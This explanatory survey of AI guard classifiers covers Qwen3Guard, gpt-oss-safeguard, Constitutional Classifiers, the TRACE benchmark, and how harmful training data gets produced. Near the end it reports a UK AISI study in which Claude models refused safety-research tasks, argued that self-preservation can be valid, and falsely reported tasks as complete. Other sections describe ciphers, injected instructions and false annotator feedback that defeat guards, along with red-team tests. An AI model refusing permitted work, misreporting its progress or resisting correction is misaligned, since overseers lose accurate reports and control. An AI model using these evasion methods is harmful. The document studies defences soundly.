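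Qwen3Guard can also label a message "controversial". To find such cases, the developers split the training data in half and trained a stricter and a more lenient model on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the developers marked an example as controversial if the two models disagreed. Users can treat controversial messages as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

In strict mode, the largest version has an F1 score of 68.9 on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, and 91.4 on Aegis, another safety test. In loose mode, it scores 82.8 on ToxicChat and 76.0 on Aegis. Only the mode changed, so much of the difference between guards' scores on such tests may come from how well their policies happen to match the labels.

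Qwen3Guard's headline result, an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt tests, is also inflated because it uses whichever mode did better on each test. A developer has to choose one mode before knowing which messages will arrive. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival from Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI.

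When Qwen3Guard judges a chatbot's reply, it adds a line indicating whether the reply was a refusal. This line would be useful for the refusal counts that Zahraei and colleagues found unreliable, although a developer should still check a sample by hand.

Another Alibaba team trained YuFeng-XGuard on 2.8 million examples, a somewhat inflated count because the team wrote out each example with several instructions. The guard gives its decision in the first token, as Llama Guard does, and can then explain it if the developer wants (*YuFeng-XGuard*, 2026). An operator can therefore block a message immediately and request the explanation only if somebody appeals.

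Operators can also add a category to YuFeng-XGuard's policy, or widen or narrow an existing one, without retraining. To allow this, its developers had another model invent rules that changed the correct label of an existing example. The method extends Llama Guard's practice of deleting categories, which also required the guard to give different verdicts on the same text under different policies.

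### Guards that reason before answering

Some guards write out their reasoning before the verdict. NVIDIA researchers tested whether this helps in a controlled comparison. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned the same Llama model on the same data twice, once with only the verdicts and once with reasoning that a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had written to explain each verdict. They then tested the resulting guards on standard safety benchmarks and on two sets of custom policies. The table shows average F1 scores:

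| Training | Standard tests | DynaGuard policies | CoSA policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 |

Reasoning made little difference on the standard tests or on DynaGuard, whose policies include bans on giving financial or tax advice. Almost all of the benefit came on CoSA, whose policies contradict ordinary safety rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting. A guard's built-in idea of harm would mislead it most on these policies, so reasoning may help it set that idea aside. One sentence of reasoning wasn't enough to get most of the gain.

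Full reasoning is slow, averaging about 300 tokens compared with about 15 for a single sentence of reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a guard that could run with or without reasoning, and its scores on the standard tests were nearly the same both ways (0.846 and 0.847). A developer with a conventional policy could therefore train with reasoning and switch it off in use.

Reasoning guards need little training data. With 5,000 examples, Sreedhar and colleagues matched the full training set's result on standard tests, and with 500 they came within 0.013 of it. Millions of examples may still help with rare harms or other languages, which these tests barely cover.

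*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that takes a policy and a piece of content, relies entirely on reasoning to decide how the policy applies, and returns a conclusion. A traditional classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so adding a rule requires new labels and retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could supply a rule against discussing cheats and change it the same afternoon. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

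Developers can use ready-made policies for some harms. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced policies for protecting teenagers, which the homework helper could use as a starting point.

In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the models, the main test gives each model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the verdict is right for all of them:

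| Model | Right on every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

These percentages understate how often the models judge a single policy correctly. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 43% of the time. Comparing gpt-oss-safeguard with the chat models it came from is more informative. Training for the task added 11 to 14 percentage points, enough for the 20b model to match the much more capable gpt-5-thinking.

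OpenAI acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that reasoning is too slow and expensive to run on everything. It also warns that the written reasoning may not reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. That reasoning could mislead a moderator who reads it to find out why the model flagged a comment.

### How current guards compare

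Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on the same material in English and Chinese. The test has 1,993 prompts, and four models wrote answers to them, along with the reasoning that came before each answer. Reasoning needs its own check because a model may work out how to do something harmful and then politely decline to explain it. Three large language models labelled everything by majority vote, with people handling cases where none of the majority could quote valid evidence. These are the F1 scores of seven of the guards, in percent:

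| Guard model | Training examples | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (7B) | 13,997 | 39.9 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | – | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86,759 | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | – | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 1.19 million | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard (8B) | 1.91 million | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
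| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 2.80 million | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

About half of the test material is unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would score roughly 73 on prompts, 63 on reasoning and 62 on answers. Llama Guard 4 scored no better overall, although its errors were mostly misses, not false alarms. Part of the problem is a difference in policy. Wu and colleagues list the Llama Guard models as limited to their predefined categories, and the original six categories include nothing on privacy or unqualified medical advice, both of which count as unsafe in TRACE.

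YuFeng-XGuard's lead calls for similar caution, because the unsafe prompts in TRACE come from S-Eval, which also supplied YuFeng-XGuard's default policy and a key part of its training data. Wu and colleagues mention no such advantage for PolyGuard, which did best on prompts and second best on reasoning and answers. YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard started from the same model, so YuFeng-XGuard's larger training set may explain why it did better on reasoning and answers, but so could the overlap with S-Eval.

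The guards' other outputs were less reliable than their verdicts. gpt-oss-safeguard was the best of four models at naming the category a prompt violated, but its F1 was only 62.3%, and PolyGuard's was 16.6%. Wu and colleagues also compared three guards' explanations with the passages that justified the correct label, and the overlap in wording never exceeded 15%. This measure penalizes paraphrasing, but some explanations were plainly wrong. In one case, gpt-oss-safeguard treated a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. A program can use the verdict to block a message, but a person should check the category before it leads to a penalty for the user.

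### When harmful messages are rare

Half of the material in TRACE is unsafe, but in most products almost all messages are harmless. This makes a large difference to precision. If *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, then:

*precision = pR ÷ (pR + (1 − p)F)*

Suppose the homework helper receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its guard has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The guard catches 900 harmful messages, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags, or 8.3%, are correct. If the developer suspended every child whose message the guard flagged, more than nine in ten suspensions would be mistakes.

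A false-positive rate of 1% is also optimistic. PolyGuard's rate on the TRACE prompts was 9.1%, with a recall of 90.4%. At those rates the guard would flag about 92,000 of the million messages, and about 1% of the flags would be correct. The developer could raise the cut-off to reduce false positives, but the guard would then miss more harmful messages.

A better solution is to have another model review the flagged messages. Suppose this reviewer keeps 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones:

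| Stage | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the guard | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Kept by the reviewer | 855 | about 500 | 63% |

Precision rises to about 63%, while recall falls only from 90% to 85.5%. The reviewer reads about 1% of the traffic, so it can be a much larger and slower model than the guard.

OpenAI uses this arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm. According to OpenAI, small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it against a detailed policy. The classifiers only have to recognize that a question about viruses is about biology, not judge whether it is dangerous. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

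The guard in front needs high recall because the reviewer never sees the messages the guard misses. If the developer lowered the guard's cut-off to give 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the same reviewer would keep 931 harmful messages and about 2,500 harmless ones flagged. Recall would rise to 93%, but precision would fall to 27% and the reviewer would have five times as much to read.

The calculation depends on how well the reviewer handles the guard's mistakes, which are harder to classify than ordinary harmless messages. Two models with similar training data may both wrongly flag the same innocent phrase. If the reviewer kept 20% of the false flags instead of 5%, precision would be 30%, so developers should measure the reviewer on messages that the guard has flagged.

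Refusals can matter again at this stage if the reviewer is an ordinary chat model. Harmful messages are about 80 times as common among the messages it reviews as in the original traffic, and it is most likely to refuse to judge those. When the reviewer refuses, the program should therefore keep the flag and pass the message to a person.

### Known failures

Guards often do badly on unfamiliar formats. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on logs of AI agents using tools and on developer-supplied policies. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a guard is 95% confident in a group of verdicts but only 60% are correct, the gap for that group is 35 points. Every public guard tested had an error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format, so a cut-off chosen using chat messages may be useless for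 agent logs.

Training on more formats helped a guard model classify unfamiliar material. Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 cases as prompts, replies, conversations and agent logs, then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on them. Its F1 score on the unfamiliar material rose by an average of 45 points, while its average on ordinary prompts and replies fell by less than half a point.

Simple disguises also work against guards. Some of the TRACE prompts hide the request with a basic cipher or encoding. On these, the F1 score for prompts fell to 48% for YuFeng-XGuard, 5% for PolyGuard and zero for WildGuard.

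The text under review may also contain instructions to the guard, a risk that Inan and colleagues acknowledged for Llama Guard. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a related problem, in which a user's message tries to make the model say a phrase that its standing instructions forbid. The 20b model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the chat model it came from. The tests used chat rather than moderation tasks, but they suggest that training a model to classify text doesn't stop it from obeying that text.

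False feedback from reviewers can reverse correct verdicts. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, asked general chat models whether social media posts were hateful, then sent each model a made-up objection from a human annotator who argued for the wrong answer. Some objections shifted the definition of hate, some gave a false explanation of the post, and some did both. On one collection of posts, the objections that worked best against each model had these effects:

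| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 22.3% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini were almost equally accurate beforehand, so ordinary accuracy didn't predict the difference. In most cases it was easier to persuade a model that a harmless post was hateful than that a hateful one was harmless. Instructions to be wary of such feedback reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

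A guard that returns one verdict and takes no replies avoids this attack, which depends on a moderator being able to argue with the model and the program accepting the model's revised answer. After such an argument, a neutral request to reassess didn't restore the original accuracy of either of the two models that Lu and colleagues tested in this way. It's safer to store the moderator's decision separately, or to have a fresh copy of the model judge the post without seeing the argument.

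Guards may also miss harm in languages that are scarce in their training data. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) gave five general chat models about 4,500 posts in Urdu or a mixture of Urdu and English, then the same posts translated into English. Depending on the model, 2.4% to 9.9% of all posts were judged harmful in English but normal in the original. The share of harmful posts missed must be higher, since many of the posts were harmless. Overall, 15.9% to 31.6% of posts got a different label in translation.

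Translation errors account for some of these changes. When Kara-Isitt and colleagues tried two other translation systems on a small sample, one changed about as many labels as the models' own translations did, and the other changed considerably more. A developer can still use the same comparison as a quick warning by translating a few hundred messages and having people read those whose verdict changes.

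These were general chat models, but the guards' training data also gives reason for concern. Qwen3Guard's developers say it supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages make up 94% of its training examples, and Urdu isn't among those 13. For languages outside that group, the guard relies mostly on what the underlying model already knew.

Fine-tuning can damage a guard even when the new data is harmless. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers, as a company might to adapt a model to its business. They gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and measured how often it refused by searching its output for words of refusal. The refusal rate fell from 85% to zero for IBM's Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard, but rose from 5% to 15% for Llama Guard 3.

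This is weak evidence about verdicts. Twenty prompts is a small sample, and a guard that correctly answers "unsafe" hasn't refused anything, which may be why Llama Guard 3 scored so low before any fine-tuning. The result for Granite Guardian is more worrying, because its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts also became indistinguishable. That would ruin its verdicts too, although the collapse might mean the training run broke the model.

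Fine-tuning on labelled moderation examples has had much better results. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard fine-tuned on a fifth of ToxicChat's labels matched a plain Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all of them. Pham and colleagues also improved a guard with little loss on its original task. The risk probably comes from training on data that contains no verdicts. A company that wants its guard to learn medical vocabulary should therefore use labelled medical messages, mix in examples like those the guard was originally trained on, and rerun its verdict tests before deploying the new version.

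## Producing the harmful examples a classifier learns from

A company that wants to retrain a guard needs labelled examples, and harmful ones are scarce. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, as in the homework helper's traffic, reviewers have to read a million messages to find 1,000 harmful ones, and only a handful of those might belong to a rare category. Developers therefore often ask a language model to write the examples, but a safety-tuned model may refuse.

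### What the training data has to contain

Suppose the homework helper's developer wants to catch requests for help making a fake ID. The training data needs harmful requests in the words children would use, including vague and misspelled ones. A classifier that checks the chatbot's replies also needs answers that actually explain how to make a fake ID. The data also needs harmless near misses, such as questions about how shops spot fake IDs or what the penalty is for using one. Without them, the classifier can get every training example right just by flagging the words "fake ID".

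A classifier can learn a shortcut of this kind from any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model from Astroware AI. The company at first translated only the harmful half of its English training prompts, so the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

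A safety-tuned generator creates a similar imbalance. It will readily write questions about how shops spot fake IDs, but it may refuse to write harmful requests or make them unrealistically mild. Harmful answers are even harder to get, because a model rewarded for partial, general help tends to leave out the details that make an answer dangerous. A classifier trained on bland answers labelled harmful may learn to flag general discussion, and its training data lacks the detailed answers it is supposed to stop.

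### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic got around this problem. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer most questions in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks what the user sends and another checks what the model writes. Anthropic built them in five steps:

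1. Staff write a "constitution", which lists categories of restricted and permitted content in ordinary language.
2. A helpful-only model writes queries covering all the categories. It then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each query.
3. Another language model looks for inadvertent refusals among the queries and answers, and the developers discard them.
4. Augmentation turns each remaining example into several, by translating it, paraphrasing it, changing the standing instructions or applying known jailbreak techniques. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
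5. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text, which they got from contractors and not from users, and fine-tune the classifiers on the result.

For a classifier that only had to catch chemical weapons, the list of permitted content included school chemistry, everyday tasks such as making a sandwich, and even harmful requests on other subjects, such as making a fake ID. Such examples teach a classifier to apply its own policy rather than a general idea of harm.

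Examples generated from the permitted list also helped the classifiers catch attacks. Including them improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data contained ordinary harmless text either way. The likely reason is that, without them, a classifier is less sure about harmless text such as chemistry homework and gives some of it high scores. To avoid flagging many harmless messages, the developer then has to set the cut-off above those scores, which lets more attacks through.

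The output classifier has to work while the answer is still being written. At each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate crosses the cut-off. Because the software can't take back a decision to stop, the highest estimate so far is what matters in use. But training on the highest estimate alone is unstable, since each example then corrects the model at only one token. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

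*training score = (1 − w) × current estimate + w × highest estimate so far*

The weight *w* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. Of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts that were checked, only 117 (1.17%) had revealed harmful information before the output classifier stopped them.

### How well the classifiers worked

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and the best-known results are split between the two. About 183 active red-teamers attacked the first, a prototype, for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. None of the red-teamers' 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product.

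The second system covered only chemical weapons. It had smaller classifiers, more training data and a much longer list of permitted content. It refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The held-out attempts used techniques missing from the training data, but they were all automated and aimed at the same ten questions. No human red-teamers tried to break this system.

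It added far fewer refusals and much less computation. Refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

Chemists would have noticed the classifiers more than other users. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, which are written for experts. The chatbot itself refused 3.6% of real users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones had learned too little chemistry.

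### What later versions changed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with its request, because some answers look harmless without the question. They then added a first stage that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier, as in the guard-and-reviewer arrangement described earlier.

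In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's own internal activations. The chatbot has already computed these, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic. Red-teamers attacked each version, and Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions:

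| System | Computation, relative to older design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are clear. The newer designs also seem more robust than the old one, but the table has too few vulnerabilities to rank the newer designs against each other. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%. Most of that improvement can't come from the new design, because their own rebuild of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

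The new classifiers still learned from synthetic examples made in nearly the same way as in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues found that an ordinary input classifier worked as an exchange classifier without any special training.

### Getting harmful text without a helpful-only model

Most developers have no access to a helpful-only model as capable as Anthropic's. One alternative is to use prompts written by people, as Inan and colleagues did for Llama Guard. These prompts are more varied and realistic than those written by models, but they cover the categories unevenly, as they did in Llama Guard's training data. New attacks from skilled people are also expensive. Anthropic paid $95,000 during its prototype test. An output classifier also needs examples of harmful answers, which a person or model still has to write.

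A publicly available uncensored model can write both. Chu and colleagues used one, keeping only the texts that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. That check was sensible for a study but would be a poor one for training data, because it discards harmful text that the existing classifier misses. A new classifier would then learn to miss the same kinds of text. It's better to have people check a sample from each category.

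Uncensored models are often weaker than the chatbots a classifier has to guard. A harmful answer doesn't need to be correct to be useful for training, but it should resemble what the guarded chatbot would write if a jailbreak succeeded. If a weaker model writes all the harmful answers and a stronger one writes all the harmless ones, the classifier may learn to recognise clumsy writing rather than harmful content. Having the same model write both, as Anthropic did, avoids this.

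HaloGuard only checks prompts, so it doesn't need harmful answers to learn from. Its constitution has 2,940 narrow subcategories, and each harmful one has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, prompts about setting fires have counterparts about investigating them. The generator writes the harmful and harmless prompts together, imitating the length and tone of a real prompt from an existing collection. About 65% of the 1.26 million training examples are harmless.

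The smallest HaloGuard model averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven prompt-classification tests, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, which is about nine times its size. Astroware took some of its real prompts from the training portions of four of those tests, so part of HaloGuard's lead may come from training on prompts in a similar style.

Astroware doesn't identify the model that wrote HaloGuard's English prompts, so that model's success is weak evidence about whether a safety-tuned model can do this job. Astroware does name the general-purpose models that translated the prompts into 46 other languages: two Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Grok 4.20. They translated most of the harmful prompts, typically refusing 5% to 20% in each language, but translating an existing prompt is an easier request to accept than writing a new one.

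HaloGuard is much worse in some languages than others. The smallest version flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in European languages and Hebrew. Astroware blames a shortage of harmful examples in the first two groups, partly caused by refusals. Its figures don't support this, because harmful prompts made up a smaller share of the data for the European group (26.7%) than for the Indic (28.7%) or Southeast Asian (30.1%) groups. A shortage of harmful examples would also be an odd reason for a guard to flag too much.

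### When refusals get into the training data

Refusals do the most damage when they are left in the training data. Sharma and colleagues say filtering them out is crucial, because even helpful-only models occasionally refuse. Astroware discovered the problem when a translator responded to a harmful prompt with a refusal in Swahili. The filter searched only for English phrases, so the refusal entered the data as a translation with a harmless label.

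Refusals mislabelled as harmful can train a classifier to flag a chatbot's safest replies. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 answers to train an output classifier and labels them all harmful, but 600 are refusals. If the harmless answers include no refusals, the classifier learns to treat "I can't help with that" as a sign of danger. If the homework helper refused 1% of a million requests, the classifier could produce 10,000 false flags, ten times the number of harmful messages.

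A filter that catches 95% of the refusals leaves 30. That is only 0.3% of the remaining 9,430 answers, but all 30 still have the wrong label, and the classifier still has no examples of a harmless refusal. The developer can do better by moving the 570 caught refusals to the harmless side:

| Treatment | Refusals labelled harmful | Refusals labelled harmless | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
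| No filter | 600 | 0 | 100% |
| Delete the refusals caught | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Relabel the refusals caught | 30 | 570 | 5% |

Someone should read a sample of the apparent refusals before the developer relabels them. More than a quarter of the supposed refusals that Zahraei and colleagues checked by hand contained an answer. A harmful answer that opens with an apology would do more damage if labeled harmless than a refusal does if labeled harmful.

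The share of mislabelled examples may also be higher in one category than the overall 0.3%. Suppose the 10,000 answers cover ten categories equally, and 500 of the 600 refusals are about weapons. After filtering, the weapons category has 500 real answers and 25 refusals, so it has lost almost half its examples, and nearly 5% of those left are mislabelled. The developer needs to set a target for each category and generate replacements, perhaps with a different model, until the category reaches it.

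To catch refusals in any language, Astroware replaced its phrase search with a model that measures similarity in meaning. The filter compares each translation with 16 stock refusals and drops it if the similarity exceeds 0.72. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine translations scored between 0.40 and 0.61.

Such filters cannot catch a translation that makes a harmful request milder. Astroware had another model compare each harmful translation with the original, but in a trial with Amharic this checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that the refusal filter and a manual review had found accurate. The company turned the checker off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, and sent prompts in those languages to a translator that had been found to accept sensitive material. Softened prompts in those languages could therefore have gone unnoticed.

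### Whether it helps to state a protective purpose

When a model refuses to generate harmful examples, explaining that they are for a safety classifier doesn't reliably help, even though the explanation is true and relevant. The blog post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports a small test in which four models were asked to rewrite 100 harmful queries as safe ones of similar length and technical level. Adding "for AI safety research" to the request increased refusals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave partial or degraded answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task.

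The test is too limited to support a general rule. It used one phrase, one set of queries and three runs, and newer models have since replaced all four models it tested. Also, although the task's result was harmless, each request contained a harmful query.

A larger study is consistent with this. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests that students made to language models while defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the student was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. The students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something risky, so Campbell and colleagues also resubmitted refused requests without these statements. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

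That fall probably overstates the effect. A model may answer a request it refused the first time even if the wording is unchanged, and retrying only the refused requests can't reveal any that would go from answered to refused. The fall also amounts to only about a dozen requests, since the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that about 140 mentioned authorisation. The models were older too, the newest being Llama-3.3-70B. Still, Campbell and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Attackers often claim to be authorised, and models may have learned to distrust the claim.

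Models can refuse a request much more often when it denies a research purpose than when it doesn't mention one. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked models to build various experiments. In one set-up, saying that the experiment was not for research raised Claude's refusal rate from 15–17% to 51% and Kimi's from 13–18% to 55%. Saying that it "might inform research" made little difference compared with giving no purpose, apparently because Claude tended to assume it was research anyway. The experiment's subject mattered more than the request's wording. Claude refused every request in a set-up about suppressing introspection, but none in two set-ups that the experimenters considered especially valuable for safety.

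The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also measured how often models refuse to help with safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Some tasks involved generating training data to change another model's behaviour, such as making it less inclined to preserve itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused, while Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often and GPT-5 rarely or never did. The institute had picked research topics that earlier versions of the two newer Claude models had reacted to, so refusal rates in ordinary safety work are presumably lower.

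When the models objected, it was often to the research itself. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 sometimes argued that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances, or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. Explaining the purpose of the research may not answer such an objection, and may even prompt it. In a real project at the institute, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help make test transcripts look like ordinary use until a researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, and Opus 4.5 refused even with the file.

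When the models worked without a user, both newer Claude models often reported that a task was complete without having attempted it. Sometimes they did the work after two or three automatic reminders. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, so the false reports look like a way of declining when there was no obvious way to refuse. But a data pipeline that relied on these reports would record an empty batch as finished. The developer should count the usable examples in each category, and can use the same count to compare a prompt that states the purpose with one that doesn't.

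## Whether safety tuning weakens judgement, and which model to start from

The Claude models that declined the UK institute's tasks understood them well enough to argue about them, so a refusal is poor evidence that a model can't judge harm. Safety tuning can clearly stop a model from answering, but that doesn't show whether it also makes the model's verdicts worse.

A single accuracy figure can mix the two effects, because:

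*share of all comments labelled correctly = share answered × share of answers that are correct*

Suppose a safety-tuned model answers 900 of the newspaper's 1,000 test comments and gets 720 right, while an uncensored model answers all 1,000 and gets 750 right. The uncensored model labels more comments correctly (75% against 72%), but the safety-tuned model is right more often when it answers (80% against 75%). The newspaper could reasonably keep the safety-tuned model and send its 100 refusals to a person. It should first compare the two models on the 900 comments that both answered, because the refused comments may be harder. If the safety-tuned model did worse on those 900, sending refusals to a person wouldn't fix those errors, and the newspaper would need a different model.

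### The same classifier from three starting points

The most direct test comes from Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers, in which Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku using the same data and training settings. One version was the base model, another had been through Anthropic's usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the third had additional helpful-only training.

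Starting from the base model produced the best classifiers, both for checking users' messages and for checking the chatbot's answers. Starting from either the helpful, honest and harmless version or the helpful-only version gave worse results.

Sharma and colleagues think that chat training leaves a model with its own idea of harm, which conflicts with the policy the classifier has to learn. Their policy covered chemical weapons but not other explosives. A model that has learned to treat any discussion of explosives as harmful has to unlearn this before it can apply the policy, while a base model has less to unlearn.

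The helpful-only result suggests that the tendency to refuse isn't the whole problem, because training a model to comply with everything didn't bring it back to the base model's level. Such training may change how a model responds to harmful requests without changing which requests it classifies as harmful. It may also be that any long course of chat training makes a model harder to change with further training. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but both are reasons against building a classifier on an uncensored chat model.

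A base model can't follow instructions, but that matters little here because fine-tuning teaches it the one task it needs. Sharma and colleagues also found that classifiers did better when they gave their verdict as the next piece of text than when they produced a score through an added output layer. They suggest this is because predicting text is closer to what the model did in pretraining. They still used the added layer for the output classifier because that simplified checking an answer as it was being written.

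Prompting a stronger model was not a good substitute for fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet increasing numbers of labelled examples, chosen from those it had got wrong when prompted without any. More examples generally made it more robust, but it still didn't match a smaller fine-tuned classifier. Each added example also made every check more expensive.

This is good evidence about one narrow policy and one small model from 2024, but it's less clear how far it extends. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard shows that a chat model can learn to apply unfamiliar policies, at least when it reasons about them first. However, OpenAI's figures don't include a version built from a base model.

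### Aligned and uncensored models as moderators

A base model is hard to use without fine-tuning, so a developer who wants to use only a prompt has to choose between an ordinary chat model and an uncensored one. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared how well the two kinds detect explicit and implicit hate speech. On a strict measure of accuracy, the more heavily aligned models scored 69.0% and the uncensored models 64.1%.

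The size of this advantage is uncertain. The 2025 preprint by Selvaganapathy and Nasim gave the same figure for the uncensored models but 78.7% for the aligned ones. The gap shrank from 14.6 points in the preprint to 4.9 in the published paper, which is the version to cite.

The comparison also doesn't show that safety tuning caused the difference. Uncensored models often differ from mainstream chat models in size, age, developer and training data. Removing a model's refusals may have damaged its other abilities. A hosted model may also come with a provider's filter or hidden standing instructions. Any of these could plausibly account for the five-point difference.

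Selvaganapathy and Nasim acknowledge the problem by describing their subject as "censorship-as-deployed" rather than safety alignment in isolation. Their result is about the models people can choose between, which is what the newspaper needs to know. It gives the newspaper no reason to expect better labels from an uncensored model, but it doesn't show that more safety tuning would improve them further.

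The aligned models were also harder to influence with political personas, which are instructions to answer as someone with particular political views. This resistance is useful if it prevents a stray phrase in the prompt from changing the verdicts. The persona test doesn't measure whether it also makes a model slow to adopt a site's unusual policy, which could be a drawback.

Personas can still change how aligned models moderate. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B became more sensitive to hate speech overall when given a left-leaning persona. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, detected more of the hate speech aimed at whichever political side their persona favoured. A new cut-off could correct only the smaller model's shift, so it's safer to leave personas out of moderation prompts.

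*Two Wrongs, No Right* suggests that safety tuning doesn't have one predictable effect on verdicts that a developer could correct for. It tested Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen models as annotators of political and offensive text. Zephyr labelled 72.9% of the offensive messages as harmless and flagged only 3.1% of the inoffensive ones. Mistral made the opposite error in a hate-speech test, flagging 60.4% of the harmless texts. On texts about abortion, all three models overused the neutral label and underestimated the share that opposed abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points.

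That study tried four kinds of prompt, including one that emphasised safety and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and none worked for every model. A prompt that makes Zephyr stricter could increase Mistral's false alarms.

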